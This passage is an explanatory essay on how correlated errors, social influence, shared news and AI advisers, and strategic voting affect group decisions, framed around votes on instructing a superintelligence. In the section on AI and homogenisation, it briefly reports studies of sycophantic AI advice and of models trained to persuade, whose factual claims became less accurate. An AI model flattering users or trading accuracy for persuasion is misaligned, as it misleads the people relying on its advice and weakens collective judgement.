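With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, a million people are equivalent to ten independent ones, and a hundred people are equivalent to nine. Clemen and Winkler (1985) argue more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent information sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

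The effective number can still overstate a group's accuracy, because it leaves out any mistake that everyone always makes, such as trusting a scale that always reads too low.

The effective number is only a rough guide to majority votes, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. In the opinion-leader model with a competence of 0.6, a vast electorate is almost always right if voters copy the leader 16 per cent of the time, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time if they copy the leader 17 per cent of the time. Between these two cases, the correlation rises only from 0.026 to 0.029, and the effective number falls only from 39 to 35.

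Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that voters' competences and pairwise correlations usually don't determine how often three or more voters are right together. One theorem covers voters who are linked only in pairs, with no further dependence among three or more. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, a majority of three is right 62 per cent of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 57 per cent of the time, less often than a single voter. A second theorem covers a family of cases in which correlation doesn't affect the majority's accuracy, so nine voters would be right 73 per cent of the time, as if they were independent. Someone who had measured only competence and pairwise correlation therefore couldn't tell whether a committee of nine was better than one person.

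### How much correlation can a large group bear?

Some guarantees hold however the correlation arises. The inequality that proved Condorcet's limit also works for correlated votes. For voters with equal competence *p* and an average correlation of *r*, the probability of a wrong majority in a vast electorate is at most

*p*(1 − *p*)*r*/(*p* − ½)².

At *p* = 0.6 this bound is 24*r*, so an average correlation of 0.001 keeps the error rate below 2.4 per cent. At *p* = 0.51 the correlation must be about 0.00001 or lower for the same guarantee. If *r* is zero or negative, the chance of error tends to zero.

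The political scientist Krishna Ladha found similar conditions in 1992. Kaniovski describes the result as an upper limit on the average correlation, below which both of Condorcet's conclusions hold. The limit is lower for larger groups.

Pivato's condition for convergence is that the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This can happen even when voters strongly influence the people close to them. Suppose a million people belong to separate circles of 21 friends, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each circle and none between circles. They are still equivalent to about 91,000 independent voters. If errors instead had a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of voters, the million would be equivalent to only about 100. A weak influence that reaches everyone can therefore remove almost all the benefit of a large electorate.

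Pivato proves that voters in a social network can meet the condition if the network is not too densely connected. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's model of deliberation, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Pivato shows that a population that met the condition before such a discussion still meets it afterwards, provided nobody is too influential. If one person's initial guess ends up counting for a tenth of everybody's final opinion, the variance of the group's answer can't fall below a hundredth of that person's variance. If everyone's initial guess was equally uncertain, the group's answer is then no more reliable than the average of a hundred independent guesses, however large the group is.

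Pivato's result also holds if voters become less competent as their number grows, as long as this does not happen too quickly. That helps the case for a very large electorate, whose members might have less reason to study each question. But the result describes what happens as the population grows without limit and the average covariance shrinks. If all of humanity relied on the same few news organisations or AI advisers, adding people would not shrink the average covariance, and a single misleading report could produce a large majority for a catastrophic instruction.

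An indirect vote, such as an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one if votes are correlated within groups, according to a 1986 argument by Guillermo Owen that Pivato cites. Suppose 60 per cent of the world's voters follow one source, and the rest form ten equal blocs, each with its own source. Each source is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In a direct vote the largest bloc always wins, so the result is right 60 per cent of the time. If each of the eleven blocs casts one vote, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. But a member of a small bloc would then have fifteen times the voting weight of a member of the large one, and someone would have to decide who belongs to which bloc.

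## How strongly do news, other people and AI advisers align people's errors?

An influence that lowers every voter's chance of being right by a few percentage points can make a large electorate unreliable. Only measurement can show how strong such influences are. Psychologists have run many experiments in which people see one another's answers. The effects of news are harder to isolate, and research on AI advisers is only a few years old.

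### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) split 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw their group's average answer to two of the questions, every member's answer to another two, and nothing for the other two.

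When students could see other people's answers, their own answers became much less spread out, but the group's error fell only slightly, and the fall was not statistically significant. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. A government consulting experts who had seen one another's answers in this way would find them clustered around a wrong figure and more confident than when they started.

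The lost spread did less harm than the paper's title suggests. Suppose the five relatives with the suitcase hear one another's guesses and all settle on the average. The family's average has not changed, but each relative is now off by the same 1 kilogram, instead of by an average of 2.6. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if a group's spread falls and the error of its average stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the students' data and found that they had. The danger is that an outsider will treat five identical answers as five separate confirmations.

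Listening to others does more damage when everyone listens to the same person. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published an experiment in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most of them were in networks of forty and revised their estimates twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. In half the networks everyone had the same number of links, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more links than anyone else.

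The spread of answers fell by more than 40 per cent in both kinds of network. In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent, because people whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less and so pulled the others towards their answers. The average did not improve in a follow-up experiment on financial forecasting. In the centralised networks, the average's error fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved very little, and their group averages did not improve.

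These networks show the opinion-leader problem on a small scale. They also show that people's errors can become correlated without the group losing information. If people move towards the average of everyone's views, their errors become similar, but the average keeps what each of them knew. Much of that knowledge is lost when they all move towards one person's view instead.

### Talking about the question

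The participants in these experiments saw numbers but could not discuss them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

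Averaging the agreed answers of four groups, twenty people in all, gave an error 49 per cent lower than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. Averaging cancels random error far better with 1,400 people than with twenty, so discussion must have reduced some of the error that people shared. Participants in a smaller laboratory version gave their highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together as a way of reaching agreement. Discussion seems to have been necessary, because answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent on questions that the groups had not discussed.

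After discussion, answers became more alike within each group but differed more between groups. Averaging answers from people in different groups therefore gave errors 26 per cent lower than averaging answers from the same number of people in fewer groups. The combined answers of five people, each from a different discussion, were more accurate than everyone's first answers combined.

This is encouraging for citizens' assemblies, but an assembly on superintelligence would face much harder questions than the height of a tower, and few would have answers that anyone could look up. Discussion across a whole society also differs from 280 separate conversations. If every group had first heard the same confident speaker, the groups' errors would probably have been much less independent.

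Political disagreement does not necessarily remove the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases. It also cites work by Baccini and colleagues in which small groups can be more accurate than large ones, depending on how strong a shared bias is.

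### Why the experiments disagree

Sample size may explain part of the difference between Lorenz's result and Becker's. Simulations using data from Lorenz's experiment suggest that it was too small to detect an improvement like the one in Becker's equal networks.

The effect of social influence also depends on the type of question. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and Becker. On many questions, most people guess too low and a few guess far too high. Lorenz's students, for example, gave an average estimate of 2,644 people per square kilometre for Switzerland's population density, which was 184. On questions like this, groups did better when some members had more influence than others. Equal influence worked better when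 the first answers didn't have this long tail of high guesses.

Suppose the right answer is 100, nine people guess 80 and one guesses 1,280. Their average is 200. If one person, chosen at random, gets a third of the total weight and all ten share the rest equally, there is a 90% chance that the extra weight goes to someone who guessed 80, which improves the group's answer to 160, and a 10% chance that it goes to the person who guessed 1,280, which worsens it to 560.

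Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical result is about how often unequal influence gives a closer answer, and they acknowledge that another measure of success could change the conclusion. For an irreversible decision about a superintelligence, the one disaster might matter more than the nine improvements. The group could also avoid both problems by taking the median, which is 80, so much of the apparent advantage of having a leader may come from the weakness of using the average.

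*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that communication is neither always helpful nor always harmful. In an earlier mathematical model, from *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the effect also depends on how diverse and accurate people are at the start. Banning discussion before a vote just because it makes people agree would therefore be a mistake.

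### News that reaches everyone

People choose channels they already agree with, so comparing a channel's viewers with other people is a poor way to measure its influence. Economists have instead looked for places that received a channel more or less by accident. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies introduced the conservative Fox News Channel in about a fifth of American towns. In a 2007 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without it, and estimated that it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That would mean it persuaded 3 to 28 per cent of its viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, depending on how one measures the audience.

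The effect can be much larger where people have fewer alternative news sources. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in 2011 that access to the channel cut the governing party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points.

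A vote for a party is neither correct nor incorrect, so these studies measure how far a shared source moves people, not how far it misleads them. They still give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose an electorate has an average competence of 0.55 on some question about superintelligence. If a misleading source lowers competence by half a percentage point, to 0.545, the majority of a million voters is still almost certain to be right, but if it lowers competence by nine points, to 0.46, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. If competence started at only 0.502, a drop of half a point would be enough to make the majority almost certain to be wrong.

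Several competing channels could push voters in different directions, so that their effects partly cancel out. This helps less when the channels all repeat the same mistaken report, which seems likely on a subject as technical as the safety of a new AI system.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A voter who distrusts one AI adviser might ask another company's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such advisers differ. It compared the answers of 71 large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by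 chance.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree when wrong more often than chance. But models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more than others did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but asking a second model may become less useful for catching those that remain.

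Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The actual majority was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

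By the same measure, ten people were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people, since the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes. Even so, Kohli's calculation shows that agreement among nine advisers may provide little reassurance.

Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of going ahead with a dangerous plan only if every adviser approves. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, including checking facts and computer code. They estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying judgements of models from different families, though the correlation between the votes themselves is lower. Suppose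 each of five advisers would wrongly approve a dangerous plan 25 per cent of the time. If they erred independently, all five would approve it about 0.1 per cent of the time. Under Li and Hai's statistical model, with a correlation of 0.6, all five would approve it about 5 per cent of the time.

### Do people who use AI become more alike?

Even when AI models give similar answers, voters may still disagree because some don't consult the models, ask different questions or reject the answers. A single model could even increase disagreement if it agreed with whatever each user already believed.

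*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested that last possibility on 30 decision tasks. Advice from a flattering AI made people's choices more alike, although 82 per cent of the experts surveyed had expected it to make them diverge. People's beliefs about what others had chosen also became more alike, but only by 0.11 standard deviations.

AI help can also make creative work more uniform. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but less varied as a group, and people who brainstormed with a language model produced a narrower range of ideas. This matters when an assembly looks for flaws in a proposed instruction, because that search benefits from members who think of different things. The studies are weaker evidence about voting, because two people can write similar stories and still disagree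 about politics.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found no simple link between using AI and thinking alike. In its experiment, people discussed controversial political subjects in small groups while an AI suggested messages. How much people used the suggestions was not significantly correlated with the diversity of opinions they ended up with around them (−0.05 and 0.10 in the two versions of the experiment).

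Effects are much larger when a model tries to change people's minds. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on average on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to persuade by up to 27 per cent. The same methods made the models' factual claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI is more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation.

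A 16-point shift is large for one conversation, though it was measured on a survey scale rather than in votes, and some of it fades. Whether such persuasion aligns an electorate's errors depends on who controls the AI models. Rival campaigns with equally good models might cancel each other out, as competing newspapers sometimes do. If everyone consulted one superintelligence, even an unintended slant in its advice would push every voter the same way, with no equally capable rival to counter it.

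### How to keep errors separate

Organisers can ask people for private answers before any discussion, to record what each person thought independently and to measure how much the discussion changed. The human experiments do not show that writing an answer first improves the discussion itself, because every participant did so. The experiments support keeping discussion groups apart until the end, since Navajas and colleagues got their best results by combining answers from people in different groups.

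The evidence that independent answers are better is more direct for AI advisers. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models use the same search results to decide how 1,189 real events had turned out. When the models answered separately and their votes were weighted by confidence, the panel was right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent for the best single model. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, lower than any of the three alone, because models that were right switched to the answers of confident models that were wrong. People seem to gain more from debate, at least in small groups working on factual questions.

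Taking advice from several AI companies instead of one adds only a little independence. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking different models is still much better than asking one model repeatedly, because Li and Hai found that a single model's repeated judgements were almost perfectly correlated. To get independent advice, a society would probably need systems that use different evidence or reason in different ways. It would also have to measure how often those systems fail together, since systems from different companies may still make the same errors.

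Choosing participants by lottery prevents an organiser or a well-organised faction from filling an assembly with people who think alike. It can't remove a mistake shared by the whole population, because a random sample will contain about the same proportion of misled people. However, it makes other remedies easier to arrange. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.01, a random thousand people are worth nearly as much as a million, and it is easier to split them into separate groups with different experts, briefing papers and AI advisers.

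Rewards may also affect how strongly people's errors align. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that people who could see others' answers gave more diverse answers when paid for the group's success than when paid for their own. Someone rewarded only for being right has a reason to copy the majority, even though the group gains more from a member who adds something new.

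### Why a good panel can look divided

If these remedies work, voters will see more disagreement, and they may take it as a sign that the process has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that even ideal advisers often disagree. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. For *K* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the chance of this is

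1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. If five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time, but they are visibly divided in 44 per cent of consultations. If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but they are still visibly divided in 61 per cent of consultations.

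As a panel of advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible division both become almost certain. If the advisers are right less than 80 per cent of the time, division eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens with six advisers if they are right 60 per cent of the time, and with fourteen if they are right 70 per cent of the time.

A narrow lead is still weaker evidence than a wide one, as in any majority vote. When fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, split eight to six, the chance that the majority is right falls from about 94 per cent to 84.5 per cent, so people can reasonably become less confident. But the split alone does not show that the advisers were incompetent or that asking several of them was pointless. Sasahara and colleagues mention evidence that a single dissenting AI makes people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement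 confuses them, so an assembly would need to know in advance what kind of split to expect.

If advisers who are each right about 70 per cent of the time on hard questions keep giving unanimous answers, they are probably sharing errors. Sasahara and colleagues call the missing disagreement a "dissent deficit", and caution that easy questions or advisers of unequal skill can also produce one. Disagreement doesn't rule out shared errors, either. In the earlier example of an electorate with misleading shared evidence, 40 per cent of voters dissented from a majority that was wrong.

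## What if people do not vote sincerely?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people vote *sincerely*, for the option that their own information favours. They might instead vote *strategically*, choosing a vote for its effect on the result, given how they expect others to vote. Selfish people have reasons to do this, but it can also be rational when everyone in the group wants the correct answer.

### When everyone wants the right answer

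A vote changes the result only if the other votes are evenly split, so a voter who cares only about the result can ignore every other case. A tie among the other voters is evidence, and it can outweigh what a voter privately knows. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that sincere voting by everyone can therefore be irrational.

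Suppose three engineers vote on whether to deploy a new AI system that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each runs a private test. A safe system passes with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.4. An engineer who sees a pass should therefore think the system is 69 per cent likely to be safe. But if the other two vote sincerely, this engineer's vote matters only when one of them saw a pass and the other a fail. Safe systems rarely fail, so a fail is stronger evidence than a pass. With two passes and one fail, the odds that the system is dangerous are

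(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6)/(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.096/0.081 ≈ 1.19,

or a probability of 54 per cent. The engineer should vote against deployment, even though the system passed the only test the engineer has seen.

If all three reason like this, they will reject every system and their tests will be useless. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this reasoning works only for someone who expects the others to vote sincerely. An engineer who expects the other two to vote no whatever they find learns nothing from their votes.

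The problem would not arise if the tests were equally reliable on safe and dangerous systems, because one pass and one fail would then cancel out. If they are not equally reliable, the problem gets worse as the group grows. With 101 engineers, a 50–50 split among the other 100 would make it almost certain that the system was dangerous. *Committee decisions* explains that in a large jury, it is generally not an equilibrium for all jurors to vote only on their own information, because at least one could do better by voting differently while the others kept voting on theirs.

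In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan showed that strategic voting need not make a group less likely to be right when its members share the same aim. The combination of voting strategies that gives such a group its best chance of being right is at least as good as sincere voting. It is also an equilibrium, because if one voter could do better by departing from it, the whole group would do better too, and the combination would not have been the best.

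If the three engineers vote sincerely, they are right 81 per cent of the time. If one always votes no and the other two follow their tests, the group is right 82.5 per cent of the time. No engineer can improve on that by changing only their own strategy. But McLennan's result doesn't guarantee that voters will find such an arrangement. The engineers would have to agree on who ignores their test, and they might get stuck in the worse equilibrium in which everyone votes no. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) proves that many majority votes have no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy without randomising, and adds that the known equilibria are usually hard to compute.

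It may be easier to change the rule. If deployment requires all three votes, sincere voting becomes an equilibrium and the engineers are right 83 per cent of the time, which is the best anyone could do with these tests. They could also show one another their results before voting.

### How high should the threshold be?

Many people would want a drastic instruction to a superintelligence to require more than a bare majority. The table gives the chance that 101 sincere and independent voters, each with a competence of 0.6, approve a proposal.

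| Votes needed | Beneficial step | Harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51) | 98% | 2% |
| 55 per cent (56) | 85% | 0.1% |
| Two thirds (68) | 8% | less than 0.0001% |

A two-thirds rule prevents nearly all the harm, but also nearly all the good. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, it is better than a simple majority only if the harm from a bad step is more than about forty times the benefit from a good one. That could easily be true of a step that might end civilisation. But a 55 per cent threshold removes most of the risk, and raising it to two thirds is worthwhile only if the harm is several hundred times the benefit.

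The political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain in their survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) that a large group decides well if the threshold lies between the share of people who vote for a bad proposal and the share who vote for a good one. Here those shares are 40 and 60 per cent. A two-thirds threshold is above both, so adding voters makes the group more likely to reject a beneficial step. A group of 1,001 would approve one less than once in 100,000 votes. With a threshold of 55 per cent, the same group would approve it about 99.9 per cent of the time and almost never approve a harmful one. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs a rough idea of how competent the voters are.

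A high threshold for change also protects whatever is already happening. If a superintelligence is already doing something dangerous, requiring a two-thirds vote to stop it makes a disaster more likely. Requiring a two-thirds vote to let it continue would be safer.

### Unanimity and innocent defendants

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that strategic voting can undo much of the protection an innocent defendant gets from requiring a unanimous verdict, even though that requirement seems to be the best way to protect them.

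Their later survey gives an example with three jurors. Each juror sees one piece of evidence, which points to the truth 80 per cent of the time, and wants to convict if the defendant is more than 70 per cent likely to be guilty. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror whose evidence points to innocence can affect the verdict only when the other two vote to convict. If those two are voting sincerely, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt. The defendant is then 80 per cent likely to be guilty, so the juror should vote to convict.

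In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied, jurors whose evidence points to guilt always vote to convict, and the rest do so some of the time, at random. If everyone voted to convict regardless of the evidence, a juror could learn nothing from the others' votes, so that cannot be an equilibrium. The table applies their model to twelve jurors whose evidence is again correct 80 per cent of the time and who want to be 90 per cent sure of guilt before convicting.

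| Rule | Convict an innocent person | Acquit a guilty person |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere votes | almost never | 93% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes of twelve | 0.4% | 2% |

When seven votes are needed to convict, sincere voting is an equilibrium, so strategic jurors have no reason to vote differently. A jury using this simple majority rule is then less likely to convict an innocent person, and less likely to acquit a guilty one, than a strategic jury that must be unanimous. As the number of jurors grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person rises towards 0.8 per cent under unanimity but falls towards zero under majority rule.

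A council of nine governments that must unanimously approve each new power for a superintelligence could make the same mistake. A government whose own tests suggest danger might still vote to approve, reasoning that its vote matters only if the other eight have found the system safe. Several governments with worrying results could do this at once, each relying on the others.

In 2000 Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published a laboratory test of the theory. Groups of three or six students voted on which of two jars was in use, one standing for a guilty defendant and the other for an innocent one. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each student privately saw one ball before voting. When a conviction required a unanimous vote, students whose ball pointed to innocence voted to "convict" 36 per cent of the time in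 groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The theory predicted 31 and 65 per cent.

Many students did vote against their own evidence, but those in the larger groups did so less often than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, groups of six convict an innocent defendant 19 per cent of the time, and groups of three 14 per cent. At the rates at which students actually voted against evidence of innocence, and if everyone whose ball pointed to guilt voted to convict, the figures would be about 7 per cent for six and 17 per cent for three. The theory therefore predicted individual votes better than it predicted how often those votes would lead to wrongful convictions.

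Real juries also talk before they vote. According to *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting*, Peter Coughlan showed that if jurors want similar enough outcomes, they can share their evidence first, and the voting rule then hardly matters. Coughlan also studied juries that must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and whose disagreements lead to a new trial. Under this rule, a juror's vote can affect the outcome even when all the others vote to acquit, so sincere voting is often rational again. In laboratory experiments, however, discussion did not entirely stop people from voting strategically.

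### When voters should abstain

If some voters know much more than others, the less informed may help the group most by abstaining. Suppose one of two voters knows the correct answer, the other thinks option A is 60 per cent likely to be correct, and a coin toss settles ties. If the second voter abstains, the group is always right. If the second voter chooses A, the two tie whenever B is correct, so the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the *swing voter's curse*.

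Acemoglu's MIT lecture *Voting and Information Aggregation* (2017) describes a model of a large election in which some voters always support one side, some know the right answer, and some are independent but uninformed. Many uninformed voters abstain. Others vote for the side with fewer committed supporters, to offset the other side's advantage and leave the decision to the informed. Under fairly general conditions, the correct option then wins almost every time in a large enough electorate. Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Palfrey found both behaviours in the laboratory. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to voters who all have some expertise, and finds that many of the less expert ignore their own opinion and abstain.

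But this theory can't explain why so many people vote. Acemoglu points out that if people voted only to change the result, even a trivial inconvenience would make turnout extremely low, whereas real turnout is often above 60 per cent. Most voters must have other motives, such as duty or a wish to express an opinion, so it would be unwise to expect the uninformed to stay away from a referendum on superintelligence.

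### When people want different things

The voters in these examples differ only in what they know. People who want different things have a further reason to mislead one another.

Suppose five people decide how many gigawatts of electricity a superintelligence may use, and the average of their answers becomes the limit. Four of them answer 20, 30, 40 and 50. The fifth wants 90, but answering 90 would produce an average of only 46. Answering 310 produces exactly 90:

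(20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 310)/5 = 90.

An organiser could restrict answers to between 0 and 100, but people would still exaggerate within that range. If the other four also want what they said, then in one equilibrium the two who want 50 and 90 answer 100 and the other three answer 0. The average is then 40, a reasonable compromise, but the answers no longer reveal what anyone wants or knows. The averages in Galton's competition and in the diversity prediction theorem are informative only if people report what they think.

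The median removes this temptation. It is 40 whether the fifth person answers 90 or 310. Someone who wants more than the median can change it only by giving an answer below it, which would lower the limit. This works if the options lie along a line and everyone has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that they have one favourite point and like an outcome less the further it is from that point in either direction. It fails for a person who wants the superintelligence to have either full power or none and thinks a half-measure is worst. It can also fail if people vote on several quantities at once and what they want on one depends on the result of another.

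The median also does not reflect how much people care. A limit of 40 might ruin the person who wanted 90, while the others would barely notice a change. Averaging gives that person more influence, but it also gives more influence to anyone who pretends to care.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any way, every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Majority rule between two options avoids this problem because nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. The median avoids it when the options have a natural order and preferences are single-peaked, which rules out some rankings.

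Choosing one ballot at random and following it would also make sincere voting each person's best strategy. But one voter would then dictate the decision, and few people would want to choose a superintelligence's instructions that way.

Sincere voting sometimes produces a bad result. Myatt (2007) describes the 1970 Senate election in New York, in which two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, ran against the conservative James Buckley. Buckley won, although the liberals received 3,605,704 votes between them, enough to beat him if their supporters had agreed on one candidate. If more of Goodell's supporters had voted strategically for Ottinger, the result would probably have been closer to what most voters wanted.

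How often people vote strategically depends on what they know about one another. *Information and strategic voting* measured how many people voted for their second choice in a laboratory election with three options. When the second choice was worth little to them, 5 per cent of people who did not know the others' preferences voted for it, compared with 17 per cent of those who did. When it was worth more, the shares were 19 per cent and almost 25 per cent. Accurate polls would therefore encourage strategic voting, and a superintelligence could provide extremely accurate ones.

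An electorate can use what its members know even when their aims conflict. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*, study large electorates that choose between two options. In their model, voters' tastes differ, but news that favours an option makes people more likely to support it. If voters' private information is independent once the facts are fixed, strategic voters can reach the result they would reach if everyone knew all the facts.

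This can fail if the same news pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose voters learn that a superintelligence could replace most doctors. Patients who had opposed giving it more power might now support it, while doctors who had supported it might now oppose it. *Preference Monotonicity and Information* calls this "preference reversal" and proves that, under many voting rules, it allows equilibria in which the electorate fails to choose what fully informed voters would choose. Such reversals are normal when people care about several things at once, and decisions about superintelligence would affect jobs, health, security and religion.

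### What changes when the prize is a superintelligence?

In a very large electorate, one voter has almost no chance of changing the result. Suppose a million people vote, and a voter thinks support for a proposal could be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. The chance that this voter's ballot decides the result is about 1 in 100,000. For a member of a 101-person assembly with the same uncertainty, the chance is about 7 per cent.

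Subtle reasoning about ties therefore matters much less in a mass vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strategic voting may be largely an artefact of models that assume people care only about the result. Even a slight preference for honesty will usually outweigh a 1-in-100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. In a council of nine, that preference would have to outweigh a much larger chance. If the other eight members are each as likely to vote yes as no, they split evenly 27 per cent of the time.

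Unfortunately, the same arithmetic discourages people from studying the question. Suppose the right decision is worth $100,000 to each voter. A member of the assembly could value the chance of deciding the vote at about $7,000, which would justify weeks of reading. For one of a million voters, the chance is worth about a dollar. Economists use the term *rational ignorance* for the resulting choice not to study. Such voters also have little reason to correct the shared biases discussed earlier.

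Larger stakes help less than one might expect. If the right decision about a superintelligence were worth $10 million to each voter, the chance of casting the deciding vote would be worth about $100 to a selfish voter, which might be enough to justify an evening's reading. An altruist who cares equally about all million voters would value that chance at $1 million even with the original stakes, because the altruist counts everyone's gains. As the electorate grows, the number of people who benefit grows as fast as the chance of deciding the vote shrinks. People who would vote conscientiously on the future of humanity may therefore have good reason to study, though many people don't think about voting this way.

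A large electorate can still be accurate despite rational ignorance if competence does not fall too quickly as the group grows, as in Pivato's result. If quadrupling the electorate halves the margin by which competence exceeds one half, the extra voters may add nothing. If the margin shrinks faster than that, the majority's accuracy eventually falls towards 50 per cent. A million voters with a competence of 0.5005 are right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for 101 assembly members with a competence of 0.6. This gives an assembly an advantage over a mass vote if its members take the work seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the best group size may still be larger than the size at which each member judges best, because extra members can make up for some loss of effort.

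Organised manipulation is a more serious danger when so much is at stake. One citizen can't do much by exaggerating, but a party, company or government that can direct a hundred thousand votes may well decide the result. It would have strong reasons to find out how others plan to vote, tell its supporters which second choice to back, add a similar option to the ballot to split its opponents' vote, and make misleading claims about what a proposed instruction would do. In ordinary politics, a group that lies or breaks its promises may lose votes at the next election, but there might be no next election if one vote could permanently settle who controls a superintelligence.

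A small council faces more direct pressure. Someone who wanted to control a nine-member council under majority rule would need to bribe or threaten at most five people. A secret ballot makes this harder, because a member who takes a bribe can vote the other way unnoticed. A high threshold makes it harder to buy approval but easier to buy a veto. If two thirds must agree, four of the nine members can block any change, and they can demand favours in return for their votes.

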